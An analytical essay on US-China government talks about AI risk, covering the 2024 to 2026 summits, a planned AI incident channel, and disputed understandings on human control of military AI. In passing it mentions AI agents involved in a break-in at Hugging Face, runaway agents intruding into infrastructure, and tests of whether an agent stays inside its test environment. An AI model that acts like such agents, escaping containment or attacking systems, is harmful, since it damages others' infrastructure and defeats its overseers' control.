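The US and Chinese governments' most detailed agreement yet on AI risk is three sentences long. They made it two weeks after rejecting Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The talks that led to it began under the Biden administration, and none has produced a limit on what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and a Foreign Ministry diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Each side published its own account, and neither announced an agreement. They did not hold a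 second round before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a bigger step for Beijing, which had suspended arms-control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, than for Washington, which had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022.

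Neither government was known to want a machine that could launch missiles, so they gave up little by promising not to build one. The promise covers only the launch decision, not the information behind it. If a model misread satellite data and produced a false warning of an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still count as being in control under the Lima statement. Neither side can inspect the other's command software to see how much it relies on AI.

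### Beijing, May 2026

The Geneva talks had no successor for more than a year after Trump returned to office. According to a summit preview from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal reported a week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the two governments were considering an official dialogue led by Scott Bessent. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold one, but he gave no date, agenda or names (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

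The summit's wider results were just as loose. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

### Two texts from Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the dialogue in September, during trade talks that began on the 20th. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that he wanted both sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state hackers, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management, rather than "a group of agents", for the break-in at Hugging Face.

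Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The AI items match almost word for word. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both lists. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
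|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in dates probably means little, since China's Commerce Ministry soon gave the deadline as the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). More importantly, neither text defines an incident or names the offices that would send and receive a warning. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

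The White House also set a limit on dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Did Xi agree to say "super intelligence"?

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". Beijing avoided contradicting Trump but kept writing "AI" in its own text.

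The term "super intelligence" makes no practical difference to the dialogue for now, because the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general. It could matter in a binding agreement, because a lawyer could read it as covering only systems beyond human ability. That would exclude a current model that breaks into a hospital's computers.

The episode is also a reason to be cautious about later American claims. The White House reported an agreement that the Chinese text does not contain, and China did not openly deny it, so China's silence about an American account is weak evidence that the account is right.

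### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Those differences showed in the following days. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrased China's Foreign Ministry as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

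Their formal meeting lasted about an hour and also had to cover trade and Iran, though the talks continued over an unplanned lunch. The AI outcomes fall into two groups.

The Chinese government published two general statements on AI. It said in its readout that both sides promised greater cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

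Everything more specific comes from the American side or has no clear source:

- **Humans in military decisions.** Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was in no written statement released after the talks.
- **"Joint guardrails".** Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would draw these up because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
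- **"Minimum guardrails".** This phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which attributes it to nobody.

Bessent gave two different rules when he described the military understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Suppose a general orders a swarm of drones to attack an airfield and the software picks each target. This would satisfy the second rule because a person launched the operation, but the first rule would probably require someone to approve every strike. The difference matters a great deal because both armed forces are developing drone swarms.

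Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever an AI system recommends. A person would then still be involved in the decision, but only to press a button.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. Both governments published the wording agreed in Lima, whereas the evidence for Shenzhen is a television interview with Bessent, who had just called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. Xi's published remark on human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xi was talking about AI in general.

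### Two ways of talking about control

Trump's statements that week seem to conflict. On the day he spoke against "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he announced the joint guardrails, although in September he had been reluctant to add any.

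Most of this is consistent given Kratsios's distinction. Trump objects to rules made by international bodies, and a private understanding with Xi gives those bodies no power over American companies. Even in the summit speech, where he called the technology "almost completely good", he said "we have to be careful".

Xi's language about human control, which he had also used in Shanghai in July, sounds stricter, but it does not forbid any particular system. The two leaders may therefore agree more about the danger than about who should make the rules. Xi wants institutions in which China has influence, while Trump will accept at most a bilateral deal.

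### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. On 21 November 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade talks. Three days later a photo caption in Caixin still gave the date only as November. By early December there was no public confirmation that the session had taken place.

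The promised exchange may have taken place without an announcement, or it may have been delayed. The governments may also count the contacts in Shenzhen as that exchange, since Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks, and in November that the summit would advance the dialogue. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue for their governments and chaired its first session together.

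The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Reuters' sources, cited by VOA, said communication had so far relied on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami. As of 4 December, the summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so it will compete with AI for their time.

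### What an incident channel can do

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He wrote that it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

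With a working channel, Washington could tell Beijing within hours which company's agents were responsible for an attack, which servers they were using and when the company expected to stop them. Chinese engineers could block those servers while the company shut the agents down. If the attack then stopped when Washington said it would, Beijing would have some reason to believe the rest of what Washington had told it.

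A bare denial would achieve much less, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. An innocent American government would always call it an accident, and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls from 50 per cent to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 per cent

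Washington could also hand over the agents' logs and the software flaws they used. A guilty government would do that perhaps two times in ten, because it would expose its methods. Replacing 0.9 with 0.2 lowers the probability of guilt to 17 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the evidence sent with the message, so the channel's usefulness depends on the records each government is willing to share.

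On the American side, companies hold most of those records, and they may not know what has happened. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only days later. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have had nothing accurate to report during those days, and a confident denial would have been wrong. A rival can also learn from logs what a model can do, so both governments have a reason to send as little as possible.

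The two sides also have to decide which officials should respond when the other government raises an AI incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The US Treasury is a sensible contact for a market crash, but for an intrusion Beijing would want to hear from people who can read network logs, and they work outside Treasury.

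No channel between the two governments can show that either is keeping a promise about weapons. A drone that waits for a person's approval before it attacks looks the same from the outside as one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step.

### The record of earlier hotlines

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but Chinese officials have often not answered in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for Biden, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the Pentagon asked for a call just after shooting down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused.

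Chinese officers can say little until the Party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time. Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the main ones resumed only after Biden and Xi met in late 2023.

Contact has worked when Beijing was willing to talk. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the Capitol riot. Beijing could not verify his assurances, but the two men already knew each other.

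One advantage of the AI channel over the military lines is that He Lifeng, a Politburo member, can reach Xi more easily than a duty officer can. Its weakness is that it belongs to the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry described the first session as held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). If Beijing suspends those talks over a chip rule, as it suspended military talks over Taiwan, the AI channel could close too. The two armed forces are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they promised in September to conclude "as soon as possible".

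### Are the talks worth having?

Supporters of regular contact think it makes each side less likely to misread the other. Chinese security officials see Anthropic's Mythos as a possible weapon, and in talks Americans can at least explain how they test such models and who may use them. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve these talks, though he considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

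American hawks and some outside analysts suspect that Beijing mainly wants time. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan said the three summits had achieved Xi's goal, to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (HeadTopics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, 2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump is its best hope of doing so.

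The timing of the chip rule is evidence against the suspicion that Beijing was using friendly talks to hold off new controls, since the rule came on the day of the summit. China then made its concession on gallium and got no public relief in return. A critic could still argue that Washington would have gone further without the summit, but nobody can check this.

Chinese commentators make the opposite charge, that talks let Washington look responsible while it tightens export restrictions. A China Daily editorial of 12 November welcomed the dialogue but said Washington was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports. Bessent replies that the United States can do both. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

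The talks may also give Trump political cover at home. He announced the joint guardrails soon after losing Congress, amid growing technology outages, and they impose no requirements on American companies until someone writes them down. But he has now promised them in public, so Democrats can hold him to that promise.

The talks do not appear to have slowed American chip controls or restrained anyone's models so far. But they take little effort, so even a small chance of preventing a misjudged retaliation would justify them. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, would require more of both governments. Each already reviews some models before release, so officials could compare how they check whether an agent stays inside its test environment, and neither side would have to hand over model weights. Tests of hacking ability would be harder to share, because the other side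 could learn from a good test what to train for.
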